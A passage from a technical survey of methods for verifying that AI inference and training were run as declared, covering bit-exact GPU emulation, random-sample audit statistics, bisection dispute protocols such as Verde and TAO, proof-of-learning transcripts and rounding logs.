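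For the attention block, Cankaya compared about 71 million intermediate values on an A100 at 4,000 tokens and found no differences. The values all come from one layer, so the comparison is a thorough test of the emulator's arithmetic but provides little evidence about other models or kernels. Cankaya also ran the complete model for 32 and 250 tokens on an A100 and again found no differences.

The tests covered one dense model on Nvidia GPUs. Cankaya read the code of a mixture-of-experts model from the same family and found no operation that the emulator lacks, but has not emulated such a model. Other researchers have worked out how AMD's chips add numbers, so a version for those chips seems feasible. The emulator does not cover training. The shortest reported run has 32 tokens, so it is unclear how well the emulator would reproduce decoding, where each request adds only one token per pass.

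Emulation also takes more computation than an ordinary run, so it suits an inspector who checks a small random sample.

### Rounding as evidence of how the prover ran the model

Exact replay lets the verifier use rounding differences as evidence instead of ignoring them, as it must with a tolerance. Each combination of GPU, software and batch size tends to produce its own pattern in the last digits, so a mismatch means that some part of the prover's record is wrong, unless a hardware fault caused it.

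Exact emulation matters for detecting settings that have only small effects. When Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100, changing the kernel for the same compressed weights produced a difference 0.99 times as large as the one from the hardware, and splitting layers across a different number of GPUs produced one 0.90 times as large. Neither was detectable against the hardware difference. An exact emulator removes that difference, so even one changed bit would be visible.

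Cankaya suggests that the prover keep only a hash of the last layer's activations at the last token of a long sequence, which avoids storing large tables. Those activations depend on all the earlier tokens and layers, so an error anywhere before them will almost always change the hash. Hashes can't be used to check whether results agree within a tolerance, because they don't show how close two different results were.

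Different setups can produce the same bits, so a match does not always identify which setup was used. The H100 and H200 give identical results, and so do some batch sizes, especially in long prefills. An inspector looking for an undeclared ninth request therefore has to repeat the decode itself and choose passes in which eight and nine requests give different results.

The pattern also does not prove which chip did the work, because the emulator produces the same bits on an ordinary processor. A prover could forge the pattern this way, but emulation would be too slow for more than a few requests.

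Batch-invariant kernels remove part of this evidence. Because their results don't depend on batch size, a customer can check a computation more easily, but an inspector can no longer use the results to check the declared batch size. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on whatever the inspector needs to verify.

### Can this work when the software keeps changing?

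The main practical objection to exact replay is that the framework, the mathematical libraries, the communication between GPUs, the compiler and every custom kernel must all repeat their results exactly. If any one of them doesn't, the outputs may not match. Much of this software is closed-source, so operators cannot fix it themselves, and any update may change the rounding without warning. Operators would have to stop updating or retest everything after each change. This would burden honest operators as much as dishonest ones, and might push work onto machines that nobody monitors.

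The objection is serious for plans such as *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), which proposes a system that could be added quickly to existing data centres and used by rival states.

For inference, the burden is smaller than the objection suggests, because Cankaya's repeatable runs used standard software without special settings. An operator can still update its software if the verifier keeps a copy of each version and has the same type of GPU. Cankaya's catalogue shows that a verifier can reproduce much of a secret library's behaviour without its source code.

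Operators also want repeatable results for their own reasons. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another trains the model on them, and rounding differences between the two can disrupt training. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's performance collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for these differences. Training went smoothly when both programs produced identical bits, but a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

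The objection is stronger against emulation. PyTorch has changed the order of addition in its normalisation kernel between versions, and each such change requires more work on the emulator. The tests on Gemma 3 4B also show that a guarantee can hold for one model but fail for another in the same software.

Exact replay on matching GPUs therefore has good experimental support for inference, while emulation has worked only for one small dense model. Cankaya's experiments used rented GPUs and chosen batch sizes. A busy service mixes prefill and decode, reuses stored results and runs on many machines, so replaying its logs exactly would be a much harder test. Training is also harder to reproduce exactly because some of its standard kernels use atomic additions. Deterministic replacements exist, and Cankaya reports that developers of the largest models already prefer them.

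## How much has to be re-run, and how is a disagreement settled?

A verifier that repeated every computation would need about as much hardware as the prover. Checking a random sample of the records takes far less computation, and the sample will probably include at least one false record if the prover falsified many. If two parties run the same computation and disagree, a referee can find the first step where their results differ and re-run only that step.

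### The chance of catching a false record

Suppose a share p of the prover's records is false, and the verifier picks k records at random and replays them. Each pick misses the false records with probability 1 − p, and all k picks miss them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Cankaya applies this to a prover that falsifies 0.1% of its records and a verifier that checks 3,200:

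1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

The table gives the chance for other cases.

| Share of false records | 300 checks | 3,200 checks | 32,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 27% | 96% |

A verifier can also use the formula to bound the share of false records when every check passes. If 0.1% or more of the records were false, 3,000 checks would all pass with a probability of at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 3,000 clean checks, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.1% of the records are false. As a rule of thumb, k clean checks limit the false share to about 3/k at the same confidence.

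The formula does not include the total number of records, so a sample of 3,200 works as well for a billion records as for a million, provided that the total is much larger than the sample. But the result limits only the share of false records. A share of 0.1% is 1,000 records in a million and a million records in a billion, so a larger operator can hide more false records under the same audit.

Sampling is almost useless against a single false record. If one record in a billion is false, the chance that 3,200 checks include it is

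1 − (1 − 0.000000001)³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00032%,

or about one in 312,500. For a 95% chance of finding it, the verifier would have to check 950 million records. Random audits therefore suit a service that may be giving a cheaper model to some of its customers, or a data centre that may be running undeclared work every day. They offer little protection against one forged answer on which a great deal depends. A customer who cares about a particular answer should have that answer replayed.

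A prover that keeps cheating faces the same risk at every audit. If 0.01% of records are false and 3,200 are checked each day, the chance of detection is 27% on the first day and 96% within ten days.

### When a check can miss

The formula assumes that a replay always exposes a false record it examines, but a verifier that tolerates small differences will miss some. If a check detects a false record with probability d, the chance of catching at least one becomes

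P = 1 − (1 − pd)ᵏ.

With 0.1% of records false and 3,200 checks, the chance of catching at least one false record is 80% for d = 0.5 and 27% for d = 0.1. Halving d has the same effect as halving the share of false records, so the verifier needs twice as many checks to compensate. The right value of d is the one for the fault the prover would choose, which may be much lower than the average over the faults the verifier has tested. If a fault always stays within the tolerance, d is zero and no number of checks will reveal it.

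False alarms can also hide real ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 3,200 honest records produce about 32 alarms, and a prover that falsified 0.1% of its records would add only about three. The verifier therefore has to check each alarm again with a stricter test, unless it uses bit-exact replay.

### What an audit costs on ordinary processors

Cankaya estimates how much computing a verifier needs if it has no GPUs and replays its sample with the software emulator. Running a model takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter used on each token. The estimate assumes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and an AMD EPYC 9965 server processor with a peak speed of 27 trillion operations per second.

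| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences checked per day | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| Tokens per sequence | 6,000 | 100,000 |
| Operations per day | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 6.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Processors, before emulation overhead | About 3 | About 275 |

The lower figure assumes processors reach only 60% of their peak speed. The higher one appears to assume full speed, and would be about 460 at 60%. Cankaya adds that emulating the GPU's order of addition probably multiplies the number of processors by at least ten, which raises the 60% figures to at least roughly 30 and 4,600. The paper's summary, that an audit takes "tens to hundreds of CPUs", fits the lower estimate but not the higher one.

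Even so, the smaller sample would need only about one hundred-thousandth of the computation for the traffic it covers, OpenRouter's roughly two trillion tokens a day. A verifier with the prover's type of GPU would need still less equipment. A single GPU could do the arithmetic for that sample in about two hours at 527 trillion operations per second, the speed Nvidia's matrix library reached in one test, though a real replay would be slower.

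The costs could be higher because the calculation leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, which can be substantial at 100,000 tokens. The tenfold overhead is also assumed rather than measured, and nobody has yet run the emulator on a mixture-of-experts model.

A more important issue is that the estimate samples 50 batches of 64 sequences, but the 96% chance of detection requires 3,200 independent picks. If the prover falsified one whole batch in every thousand, 50 random batches would have only a 5% chance of including a false one. The verifier should therefore take one sequence from each of 3,200 batches. This should take an emulator about the same amount of computation, because it needs to know the batch size to work out the rounding but does not need to compute the other sequences in the batch.

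### Settling a dispute by bisection

If the verifier trusts its own machine, a failed replay settles the matter for it, but an outsider cannot tell which party made the mistake. A referee could run the whole computation a third time, but would need enough hardware to have done the original job itself.

In 2013, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described refereed delegation, a procedure for ordinary computer programs that requires less computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to neural networks. Both parties run the computation, save its intermediate states, and commit to them with hashes. If they start from the same state and finish with different ones, they must enter some step with the same state and leave it with different ones. The referee finds that step by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of steps that could contain it.

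Suppose a computation has 1,024 steps, and one party falsifies step 700. The parties agree on the starting state and disagree on state 1,024, the state after the last step. The referee asks both for their hash of state 512. The hashes match, so the referee searches the second half of the computation.

| Question | State compared | Do the hashes match? | Steps still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
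| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

The referee obtains state 699, checks it against the hash that both parties gave, runs step 700, and sees whose state 700 is right. Settling the dispute took ten questions and one step of computation instead of 1,024 steps. Because each question halves the range, a computation of about a million steps needs 20 questions.

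The dishonest party gains nothing by giving false hashes during the search. False hashes may lead the referee to a different step, but the parties will still agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it. The honest party computed that step correctly, so the dishonest party loses.

The procedure needs only one honest party, whereas a majority vote needs most parties to be honest. But it can't identify the right answer if both parties are wrong. If their answers match, no dispute arises, and if they differ, the referee rejects one wrong answer and accepts the other. Arun and colleagues therefore want providers that are unlikely to collude or share a fault, as two customers of the same data centre might.

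### Why rounding breaks the search

Suppose the honest party uses an H100 and the dishonest one an A100. Rounding makes their states differ after the first step, so their hashes differ at state 512, then at state 256, and so on until the search ends at step 1. The referee runs step 1, perhaps on a third type of GPU, and may get a result that matches neither party's. The referee still knows nothing about the fraud at step 700, and if every mismatch counted as cheating, the honest party would be found guilty.

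The parties can use arithmetic that gives the same bits on every machine, or the referee can ignore differences small enough to have come from rounding.

### Verde and its reproducible operators

Arun and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Gensyn, chose exact arithmetic. Their protocol, Verde, works for both training and inference. It locates a disagreement in two phases. The first finds the training or inference step where the parties' results first differ. The second finds the first operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, where they differ.

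Saving and hashing the model after every step of a long training run would be slow. For a model with 8 billion parameters, hashing the weights and the optimiser's internal values takes about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor. The parties therefore save only N checkpoints at first. If they disagree, each re-runs the one disputed interval and saves N more checkpoints inside it, and so on until an interval is a single step. The extra work is at most

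1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + …

of the original run. With 20 checkpoints this comes to about 5%, and the saved weights of the 8-billion-parameter model take up several hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints it falls to about 1%, but storage rises to a few terabytes. Verde does not halve the range as in the example above, because sending 100 short hashes at once is quicker than several rounds of questions.

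In the second phase, each party lists every operation in the disputed step with hashes of its inputs and outputs. These lists must match the checkpoint hashes from the first phase, so a party cannot change its account between phases. The referee finds the first entry on which the lists differ and compares the details:

- If the parties name different operations, the referee looks up the correct one in the client's model.
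- If they give different inputs, the referee checks which input matches the checkpoint or the earlier operation it is supposed to come from.
- If only the outputs differ, the referee runs the operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The team wrote RepOps, a library of reproducible operators, to make honest runs agree. In a matrix multiplication, RepOps computes different entries of the result in parallel but adds the terms of each entry one after another in a fixed order. It also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines. The next table shows how much longer models took with RepOps than with PyTorch's standard kernels, in 32-bit arithmetic.

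| Model and GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters), A100 | 84% longer | 312% longer |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, T4 | 218% longer | 374% longer |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, A100 | 58% longer | 67% longer |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, A100 | 98% longer | 126% longer (fine-tuning) |

The paper's introduction gives an overhead below 30% for large matrix multiplications alone, but its benchmarks show about 35% on a T4 and 60–70% on an RTX 3090.

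Two providers running the 8-billion-parameter model with RepOps would together use about four times the computing time of one ordinary run, which is still far less than a cryptographic proof needs. A commercial service would probably slow down more than the table suggests, because RepOps supported only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU in these tests, while most services use faster 16-bit formats and spread large models over several GPUs.

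Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* reports that Verde and RepOps now run inside Judge, a service that supplies AI verdicts to a prediction market. Ortega, Decker and Boneville, in *Introducing REE*, present a packaged version of the system that supports more than 40 open models and issues a receipt with each answer. Anyone can check that nobody has altered the receipt, but only a second run shows that the model produced the answer. Neither post reports how many disputes have arisen or what it took to settle them.

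Alves and colleagues' platform also relies on repeated runs producing identical bits. A result stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period. If somebody does, a committee repeats the run and votes on whether the bytes match.

### Searching with a tolerance

In TAO, Yao and colleagues keep ordinary GPU kernels and allow for rounding during the search. The prover posts a result and a deposit, which it loses if it cheated. During a challenge period, anyone may re-run the computation and open a dispute if the outputs differ by more than the published thresholds.

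The prover then divides the model's operations into several parts. The challenger names the first part whose output exceeds its thresholds, which means it accepts everything before that part. They repeat this on the named part until only one operation remains. With 1,024 operations and four parts per round, this takes five rounds.

Both sides have now agreed on the inputs to the disputed operation, so differences from earlier operations no longer matter. If the prover's output fails the analytic bound, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the members of a small committee run the operation on their own machines and vote using the measured thresholds. This takes little computation, but most of the members must be honest.

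In normal use, TAO lengthened inference time by 0.3% on Qwen3-8B, while RepOps nearly doubled it for a Llama model of the same size. Both measurements used 32-bit arithmetic. TAO's speed comes with a less certain verdict, because the outcome of a dispute may depend on a vote.

Small changes at many operations, each within its threshold, could in principle add up. Lim and Yong cite a 2026 result by Zamir, who built networks in which small deviations at each layer steer the final output. Yao and colleagues' own attacks on ordinary models failed under the measured thresholds, so the risk seems greatest when the prover also prepared the model. A client can reduce this risk by requiring weights from a source the prover does not control.

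Dispute procedures of this kind catch a false result only if somebody re-runs the computation during the challenge period. Otherwise the result becomes final. Yao and colleagues assume that challengers have about as much computing power as the prover. Somebody also has to pay the challengers, even though their re-runs usually find no error. Random audits are one way to decide which results to re-run.

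### Proving a sample of the layers

Both replay and bisection require someone to have the weights. Lim and Yong's verifier does not need them, because it checks cryptographic proofs of sampled sections instead of replaying those sections. The sample always includes the first and last sections, which tie the computation to the prompt and the answer.

In the largest test, on Llama 2 70B, the prover generated proofs for the two end sections and three of the other 161. The researchers ran the test once, on a server with 2 terabytes of memory and no GPU.

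| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Converting the model to integers and committing to its weights (once per model) | 5.4 hours |
| Running the integer model, with room for 8 tokens | 13.5 hours |
| Committing to the values between sections and proving five sections | 21 minutes |
| Verifying the proof | 46 seconds |

Running the integer model took most of the time for each request because the program used only one processor thread. The proof is 4.3 megabytes.

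If exactly one of the 161 optional sections is false, three random picks find it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. With 20 picks, the probability would be 12.4%. These probabilities are values of d in the sampling formula. If 0.1% of requests each contained one false section, the verifier would need about 161,000 three-pick proofs for a 95% chance of catching one, compared with 3,000 complete replays.

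A single false section is the hardest to catch, but it saves the prover little work because all the other sections must still be correct. A prover that used a cheaper model throughout would falsify many sections, and checking a few would probably expose it. Low coverage is therefore a bigger concern when the prover wants to change an answer than when it wants to save money.

Proving more sections takes longer. With TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, proving 7 of 47 sections took 277 seconds and proving all 47 took 1,256 seconds. Lim and Yong also packed twelve short requests into one proof, which took 182 seconds instead of an estimated 1,188 for separate proofs. But the twelve requests share one random selection of sections, so the verifier gets one chance to catch a false section instead of twelve.

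A penalty can make up for a low chance of detection if it is large enough. A prover that cares only about its expected profit will be deterred when

a × d × F > g,

where a is the probability of an audit, d the chance that the audit finds the fault, F the penalty, and g the gain from cheating. With d = 3/161, the penalty must be at least 54 times the gain if the verifier audits every request, and 537 times if it audits one in ten. Lim and Yong's employer, TrueOpen, plans to use the method in a commercial network, where deposits could provide such penalties.

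## Can a training run be checked by re-running parts of it?

A verifier can sample and replay pieces of a training run much as it samples answers, but training is harder to repeat than inference. Training proceeds in steps. At each step, the program runs a batch of examples through the model and calculates the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted them. A backward pass then works from the last layer to the first to find the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The program uses the gradient to update the weights:

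Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η gₜ

W stands for the weights, g for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the update.

The weights stay fixed during inference, but in training a rounding error at one step changes them slightly. The next step then computes its gradient from those changed weights and adds another error. The backward pass also varies more than the forward pass because some of its standard kernels use atomic additions.

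Fully repeating a three-month training run would also take three more months on the same number of chips. Training has no shortcut like replaying a long answer in a single prefill, because the original run already processes many tokens or images in each pass.

### Restarting from the prover's checkpoints

The verifier can limit the drift much as teacher forcing does for text. It loads a checkpoint that the prover committed to, runs the steps up to the next checkpoint, and compares its weights with the prover's. It then discards its own weights and starts the next segment from the prover's, so rounding errors can build up only within a segment. The verifier can also replay several segments in parallel or check just a few.

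Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured how much it helps to restart from the original run's weights. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 78,000 steps and then repeated the run with the same initial weights and batches. The final weights of the two runs were 0.955 times as far apart as those of two independently trained models. When the researchers restarted from the original run's weights at every step, the largest error was 0.001 on the same scale.

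Deterministic kernels helped less. They reduced the error of the full repeat to 0.569, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They brought no improvement for the larger ResNet-50. For ResNet-20, restarting once per epoch (one pass through the training data, here 390 steps) gave a smaller error than the deterministic kernels without affecting speed or accuracy. Developers often save checkpoints that frequently anyway.

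### Training transcripts and the first distance threshold

In Proof-of-Learning, the prover keeps a record of the run. This record, which later papers call a training transcript, contains the checkpoints, the examples used at each step, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The prover encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The verifier then works through four steps.

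1. It checks the starting point. If the prover claims to have started from random weights, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares them with the claimed distribution. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs its own transcript.
2. It calculates how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. In each epoch, it selects the segments with the largest movements and replays them.
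4. It accepts a segment if the replayed weights lie within a distance δ of the claimed ones.

Jia and colleagues chose the largest movements because honest updates tend to be small and because a forger's errors should be easier to see in a large one. The test of the starting point detected that weights were no longer random after an average of seven training steps for ResNet-20 and a single step for ResNet-50.

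The threshold δ has to be larger than the error of an honest replay and smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. That upper limit is loose for a short segment, because the weights may move only a small part of that distance during it.

The prover can keep its data private until the verifier asks for particular examples, then prove with the published hashes that it has not changed them. This protects less than it seems to when a run has many epochs. If the verifier replays a random 5% of the steps in each of 200 epochs, it will see more than 99.99% of the examples at least once:

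1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99997.

In a run with only one epoch, it would see 5%.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes using training transcripts to enforce rules on large training runs, including rules agreed between rival states. A transcript shows only what the chips' owner chooses to declare, so the chips' firmware would also occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to supply a transcript that explains each snapshot. The two sides would then check that retraining from the transcript leads to the saved weights and that no other valid transcript does. This would account for what the sampled chips did and show that they took no part in a forbidden run.

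Inspectors could use a verified transcript to determine the total amount of computation, the kinds of data, and the share of steps that used reinforcement learning. Shavit presents the plan as a design with unsolved problems, including the need for a stronger form of Proof-of-Learning. Many chips already sold also lack the security features the plan needs.

### Measuring the error of a segment

A fixed distance is a poor tolerance because some segments move the weights much further than others. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, divide the replay error by the distance that the segment moved:

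e = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / m.

Here Wᵢ is the claimed set of weights at the end of the segment, Ŵᵢ is the replayed set, and m is the average of their distances from the weights at the start of the segment.

Suppose a model has only two weights.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 2.000 | 0 |
| Claimed end | 1.300 | 2.400 | 0.500 |
| Replayed end | 1.303 | 2.396 | 0.499 |

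The two ends differ by 0.003 in one weight and 0.004 in the other, which is a distance of

√(0.003² + 0.004²) = 0.005.

Dividing by 0.4995 gives an error of about 0.01, so the replay missed the claimed end by about 1% of the segment's movement. If the segment had moved only 0.01, a miss of 0.005 would give an error of about 0.5. No verifier should accept that as rounding without strong evidence that honest runs vary that much.

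Because honest replays vary, Choi and colleagues define reproducibility as a probability. A segment is (ε, δ)-reproducible if

Pr(e < ε) > 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, for example, more than 99% of replays must end within 5% of the segment's movement. In this definition δ is a failure probability, whereas in Proof-of-Learning it is a distance.

Other papers use slightly different denominators. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) divides by the replayed movement alone, which changes the error in the example by less than 1%. The difference is noticeable only in bad segments. If the prover claimed that the weights had not moved at all, the error would be 1 by the *SciCheck* formula and 2 by that of Choi and colleagues, so a tolerance chosen for one formula should not be used with the other.

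### Fixing the data order before training

Researchers later produced false transcripts that early versions of Proof-of-Learning accepted. Choi and colleagues responded by restricting the prover's choices and adding low-compute tests for every segment.

They derive the random seed of the run from the training data:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r).

H is a hash function, the d's are the training examples, and r is a short number the prover picks so it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. Changing a single character of one example changes the seed and reshuffles the dataset, so the prover cannot swap in different data later and keep the same order.

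The verifier then tests whether the checkpoints fit that order. Choi and colleagues found that a language model briefly memorises the text it has just seen. They measure memorisation as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on example d).

If the average loss on held-out text is 3.2 and the loss on an example is 2.9, M is 0.3. On average, M was highest at the first checkpoint after the segment containing the example, then gradually fell. If the claimed data did not produce a checkpoint, this peak should be missing or in the wrong place.

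The test needs no retraining and worked with 1% of the examples. Choi and colleagues estimate that applying it to the whole run, together with checking the hashes, takes 1.3% of the original training computation. A verifier can therefore test every segment this way and replay only the suspicious ones.

Replay can reveal data that the prover left out of the transcript, which memorisation tests cannot do because the verifier has no copy of that data to test. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They secretly added data to one segment at a time, either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more from a different one. The altered segment usually stood out because the weights changed more than normal during it, and a replay confirmed the mismatch. Small additions to a few segments could still go unnoticed, so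 the method does little to rule out hidden behaviour trained into the model.

### Recording how numbers were rounded

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the numerical differences between GPUs instead of tolerating them. The prover and verifier use different types of GPU, but both compute in a 64-bit format and round each layer's output to 32 bits, in both the forward and backward passes. The 64-bit results differ only in their last digits, which rounding usually removes.

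It fails when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one machine may round up while the other rounds down. Such cases are rare, but in the experiments they were enough to make the models diverge. The prover therefore logs which way it rounded, and the verifier rounds the same way.

The next table uses whole numbers in place of the 32-bit values.

| Prover's result | Verifier's result | Prover rounds to | Verifier would round to | Log entry | Verifier uses |
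|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4999 | 2.5001 | 2 | 3 | Down | 2 |
| 3.0001 | 2.9999 | 3 | 3 | Ignore | 3 |

The second row shows why the prover must not log every direction. The prover rounded 3.0001 down to 3, but if it logged "down", the verifier would round its own 2.9999 down to 2. The prover therefore records a direction only if its result is further than a threshold from the nearest rounded value. With a threshold of 0.4, it records directions for results between 2.4 and 2.6 and writes "ignore" for 2.7 or 3.0001.

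The best threshold depends on the operation. For convolutions, which involve many additions, Srivastava and colleagues found a threshold of about 0.31 times the spacing between 32-bit values. For normalisation it was 0.499 times the spacing, because the GPUs' results hardly differed and only those very close to the midpoint needed an entry.

The method gave identical weights for every pairing of three Nvidia GPUs (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti), both in training a 23-million-parameter ResNet-50 from scratch and in fine-tuning a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on Shakespeare. Because the weights matched exactly, the parties could compare hashes and use bisection to find the first disputed checkpoint.

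The team also had to correct the random numbers. With the same seed, PyTorch produced the same list on all the GPU types tested only if the list had no more than 40,960 values, so they built longer lists from shorter ones. A verifier therefore needs to check the random-number generator as well as the seed.

The next table gives the costs for one training step.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
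| Log with one decision per byte | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log after packing five decisions into a byte and compressing | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Decisions the verifier had to correct | About 25 | About 21 |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Prover's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Verifier's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |

Each decision has three possible values, so five decisions fit in one byte (3⁵ = 243 combinations). Almost all of the log goes unused, since the verifier corrected only about one decision in 18 million for ResNet-50. At 96 megabytes per step, the 100-epoch run of about 78,000 steps would need 7.5 terabytes of logs.

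Srivastava and colleagues report that, for GPT-2, Proof-of-Learning would need more than 140 times as much storage as their method. That figure assumes a checkpoint at every step, but Jia and colleagues found one per epoch adequate for their models.

Rounding to a coarser grid makes disagreements rarer. When the researchers also set the last five or six digits of each 32-bit number to zero, they found no disagreements between GPUs in the steps they counted, and the models performed about as well as before. But coarser rounding took longer, and they counted only a few steps, so a long run could still have disagreements. Predicting where the log is unnecessary remains an open problem.

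A prover that knew the verifier's GPU could influence the few results that lie near a midpoint, but this would let it change the final weights only slightly. Switching GPUs without the log changed the final weights by a distance of 1.1, compared with 133 for shuffling the training data differently.

The verifier in this scheme repeats the entire run, which takes 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as training without rounding or logs. A cryptographic proof takes far longer. A 2024 proof system that Srivastava and colleagues cite took 22 minutes for one step of a 10-million-parameter image classifier, while logged training and auditing took 6 seconds for a comparable step. For the verifier to replay only selected segments, the prover would also have to keep full checkpoints, since training cannot be restarted from a hash.

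### Drawing segments at random

*SciCheck* again uses a numerical tolerance. The prover divides the run into segments of 50 steps and commits to all the checkpoints of an epoch with one Merkle root. The verifier then replays segments chosen by random numbers that become available only after the commitment.

The verifier sets the tolerance by training its own model, replaying parts of that run, and multiplying the largest error by ten. It also uses this run to train a statistical detector for unusual gradients in the prover's reports.

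Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. They altered gradients, corrupted the training data, or skipped part of the training and filled the gap with made-up records. Replaying ten segments was enough to reject every run with altered gradients or corrupted data, because those changes affected the whole run.

Runs with skipped training were harder to catch because most of their segments were genuine. When 10% of a run was false, the replays missed it in 31–49% of trials, depending on the network. The miss rate fell to 2–4% when 30% was false and to zero when half was false. These rates roughly match the sampling formula, which predicts 35%, 3% and 0.1%. Replaying 29 segments instead of ten would give the verifier a 95% chance of catching a run that was 10% false.

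The statistical detector could not distinguish made-up records from honest ones, because the prover had copied the made-up ones from genuine training. The detector analyses only what the prover reports, so it cannot substitute for a replay.

The tolerance was a weakness for the convolutional network, whose kernels did not produce exactly the same results each time. Depending on the reference run, its tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a replay can differ from the claimed weights by most of the distance the weights moved during the segment and still pass. In one trial the prover had stopped training after 35 of a segment's 50 steps. The error was 0.58, but the tolerance was 0.65, so the segment passed. About 3% of honest runs of this network also failed the replay.

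Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run. A verifier that checks many runs with the same settings could perhaps use one reference run for all of them, although the experiments showed that a single run can give an unrepresentative tolerance.

Two parts of the protocol still need work. The prover must not learn from early selections which later segments will go unchecked, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding independently for each segment whether to check it. The prover could then delete the unselected checkpoints after each epoch, which they estimate would reduce storage by a factor of 5 to 17. The verifier should also confirm that each segment starts with the weights that ended the previous one and that the last segment ends with the delivered model. Comparing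 hashes is enough, but the published protocol does not yet require this check.

### Replaying a few layers at a time

Even one training step of a large model may not fit in the protected memory where a client can check secret weights. Jin and colleagues therefore divide fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) into blocks by layer as well as by step. A block might contain four neighbouring layers over eight steps.

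As in the inference check, the prover stores the values that pass between groups of layers. It also stores the gradients that cross the same boundaries during the backward pass, along with the weights and the optimiser's internal values at the start and end of each block.

The next table shows the resources used to fine-tune Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, on 2,048 examples. Training took 115 seconds when no records were kept.

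| Block size | Extra training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers × 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| 4 layers × 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| 4 layers × 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |

Larger blocks leave fewer boundaries to store and hash, so they slow training less. But they take longer to check, and the replay error grows with the number of layers and steps, because more rounding differences accumulate before the comparison. In the tests, the errors remained small at every block size, and the attacks that Jin and colleagues tried needed weight changes orders of magnitude larger.

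Their measure of error can hide skipped training because it divides the difference in weights by the size of the weights, not by how far they moved. Suppose a block's weights have a norm of 100 and move by 0.5 during training. If the prover skipped the block and left the weights unchanged, the relative error would be only 0.5%, although the error would be 100% of the movement. The tolerance for short blocks therefore has to be far below the movement that honest training would cause.

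Storage is the largest overhead. Even with the largest blocks, an hour of training at the measured speed would produce about 5 terabytes of records. The prover can save space by keeping fewer checkpoints and recomputing the missing ones on request. The recomputed checkpoints must match the original hashes, so the prover's re-run has to be identical bit for bit, though the verifier's does not. Some layers of an image model in the tests had no deterministic kernels, so the prover had to keep every checkpoint for those layers.

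### How far is this from frontier training?

The experiments cover much smaller training runs than those of the leading AI developers.

| Study | Largest model | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Training an image classifier on 50,000 small pictures |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Training on 8.8 billion tokens with four GPUs |
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | Fine-tuning on 1.1 million tokens |
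| Nguyen and colleagues | About 500,000 parameters | Training three kinds of small network |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Fine-tuning on 2,048 examples |

Choi and colleagues also examined published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters, but only for memorisation. The test with a 14-billion-parameter model is the closest to a frontier model in size, but it lasted about two minutes. Shavit described the large runs of 2023 as using hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

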